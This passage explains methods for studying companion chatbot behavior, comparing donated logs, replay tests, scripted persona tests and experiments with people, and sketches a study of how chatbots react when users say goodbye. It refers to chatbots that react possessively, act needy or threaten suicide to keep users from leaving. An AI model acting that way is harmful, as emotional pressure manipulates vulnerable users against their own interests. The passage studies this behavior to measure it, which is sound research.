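The table compares the main ways of studying a chatbot's behavior. The entries for speed don't include the time researchers spend writing their codes and software.

| | Donated logs | Replay tests | Scripted persona tests | Experiments with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over input | None | Researchers choose from real messages | Researchers set both wording and timing | Researchers control the chatbot's side |
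| Repeatability | Others can recode the text but not rerun the chat | High while the model stays available | High with fixed lines, lower if the user adapts | Needs new participants |
| Cause and effect | Weak | Can show what changes the next reply | Can show what changes the chatbot's replies | Can show what changes people's behavior |
| Length and history | Up to several years | Real history, often cut short | Often 4 to 20 turns | Usually minutes to weeks |
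| Coverage of rare cases | Good if the people affected donate | Only cases already in a log | Can stage rare situations, but rare replies need many runs | Poor, and often unethical |
| Risk to people | Loss of privacy | Loss of privacy, usually from shorter excerpts | Very low | Distress or unwanted influence |
| Speed after a model update | Months | Days | Days, or weeks if done by hand | Weeks or months |

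Researchers can script a breakup whenever they like, but they may need many runs to see a rare response. If a chatbot threatens suicide in 1 of 1,000 replies to a breakup, 200 runs have only an 18% chance of producing a threat, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs. Donated logs have a different problem, selection bias.

Even short experiments can affect people. After the experiment with Jessie, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, and another replied that the chatbot was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. Through such screenshots, lines written for an experiment can also end up among public transcripts, where later researchers might count them as replies from a real companion chatbot.

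### Using logs and scripts together

Researchers could begin by searching donated logs and interviews for situations in which a chatbot seemed to pressure someone. If they chose the man who said he was tired of studying, they would collect similar messages from other logs and write ten versions in which a user mentions being busy, making friends or feeling better. They would also write ten messages about something neutral, such as the weather, to tell whether the chatbot acts needy only when the user might leave or all the time.

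A program would then send these messages to each app in random order, through the same website or phone app that real users have. Half of the accounts would be new, and the other half would have a month of daily chats. If the app reacted possessively to 10% of the neutral messages and 20% of the others, the team would need about 200 replies to each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team should also leave the accounts open for a few days to record notifications, and repeat the test after each major update.

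Finally, the team would collect new logs from the same apps and weeks, recruiting users without regard to whether they had been harmed. It would find every message in which a user mentioned being busy or feeling better, and code the replies with the definitions used for the scripts. People would have to read a sample of the flagged and unflagged replies.

The researchers who surveyed Character.AI users could now do a rough check of this kind on the goodbye study by coding the chatbots' replies in their 4,664 donated sessions. If 12% of the sessions contain a goodbye, they would have about 560 replies to compare with the 26.5% rate from the scripted test. A modest gap could be due to donors removing material from their logs or to changes in the app. If the rate in the logs were only 5%, the researchers could rerun the script with real users' goodbyes, sent after conversations as long as those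 users' own, and see whether the scripted rate fell too.
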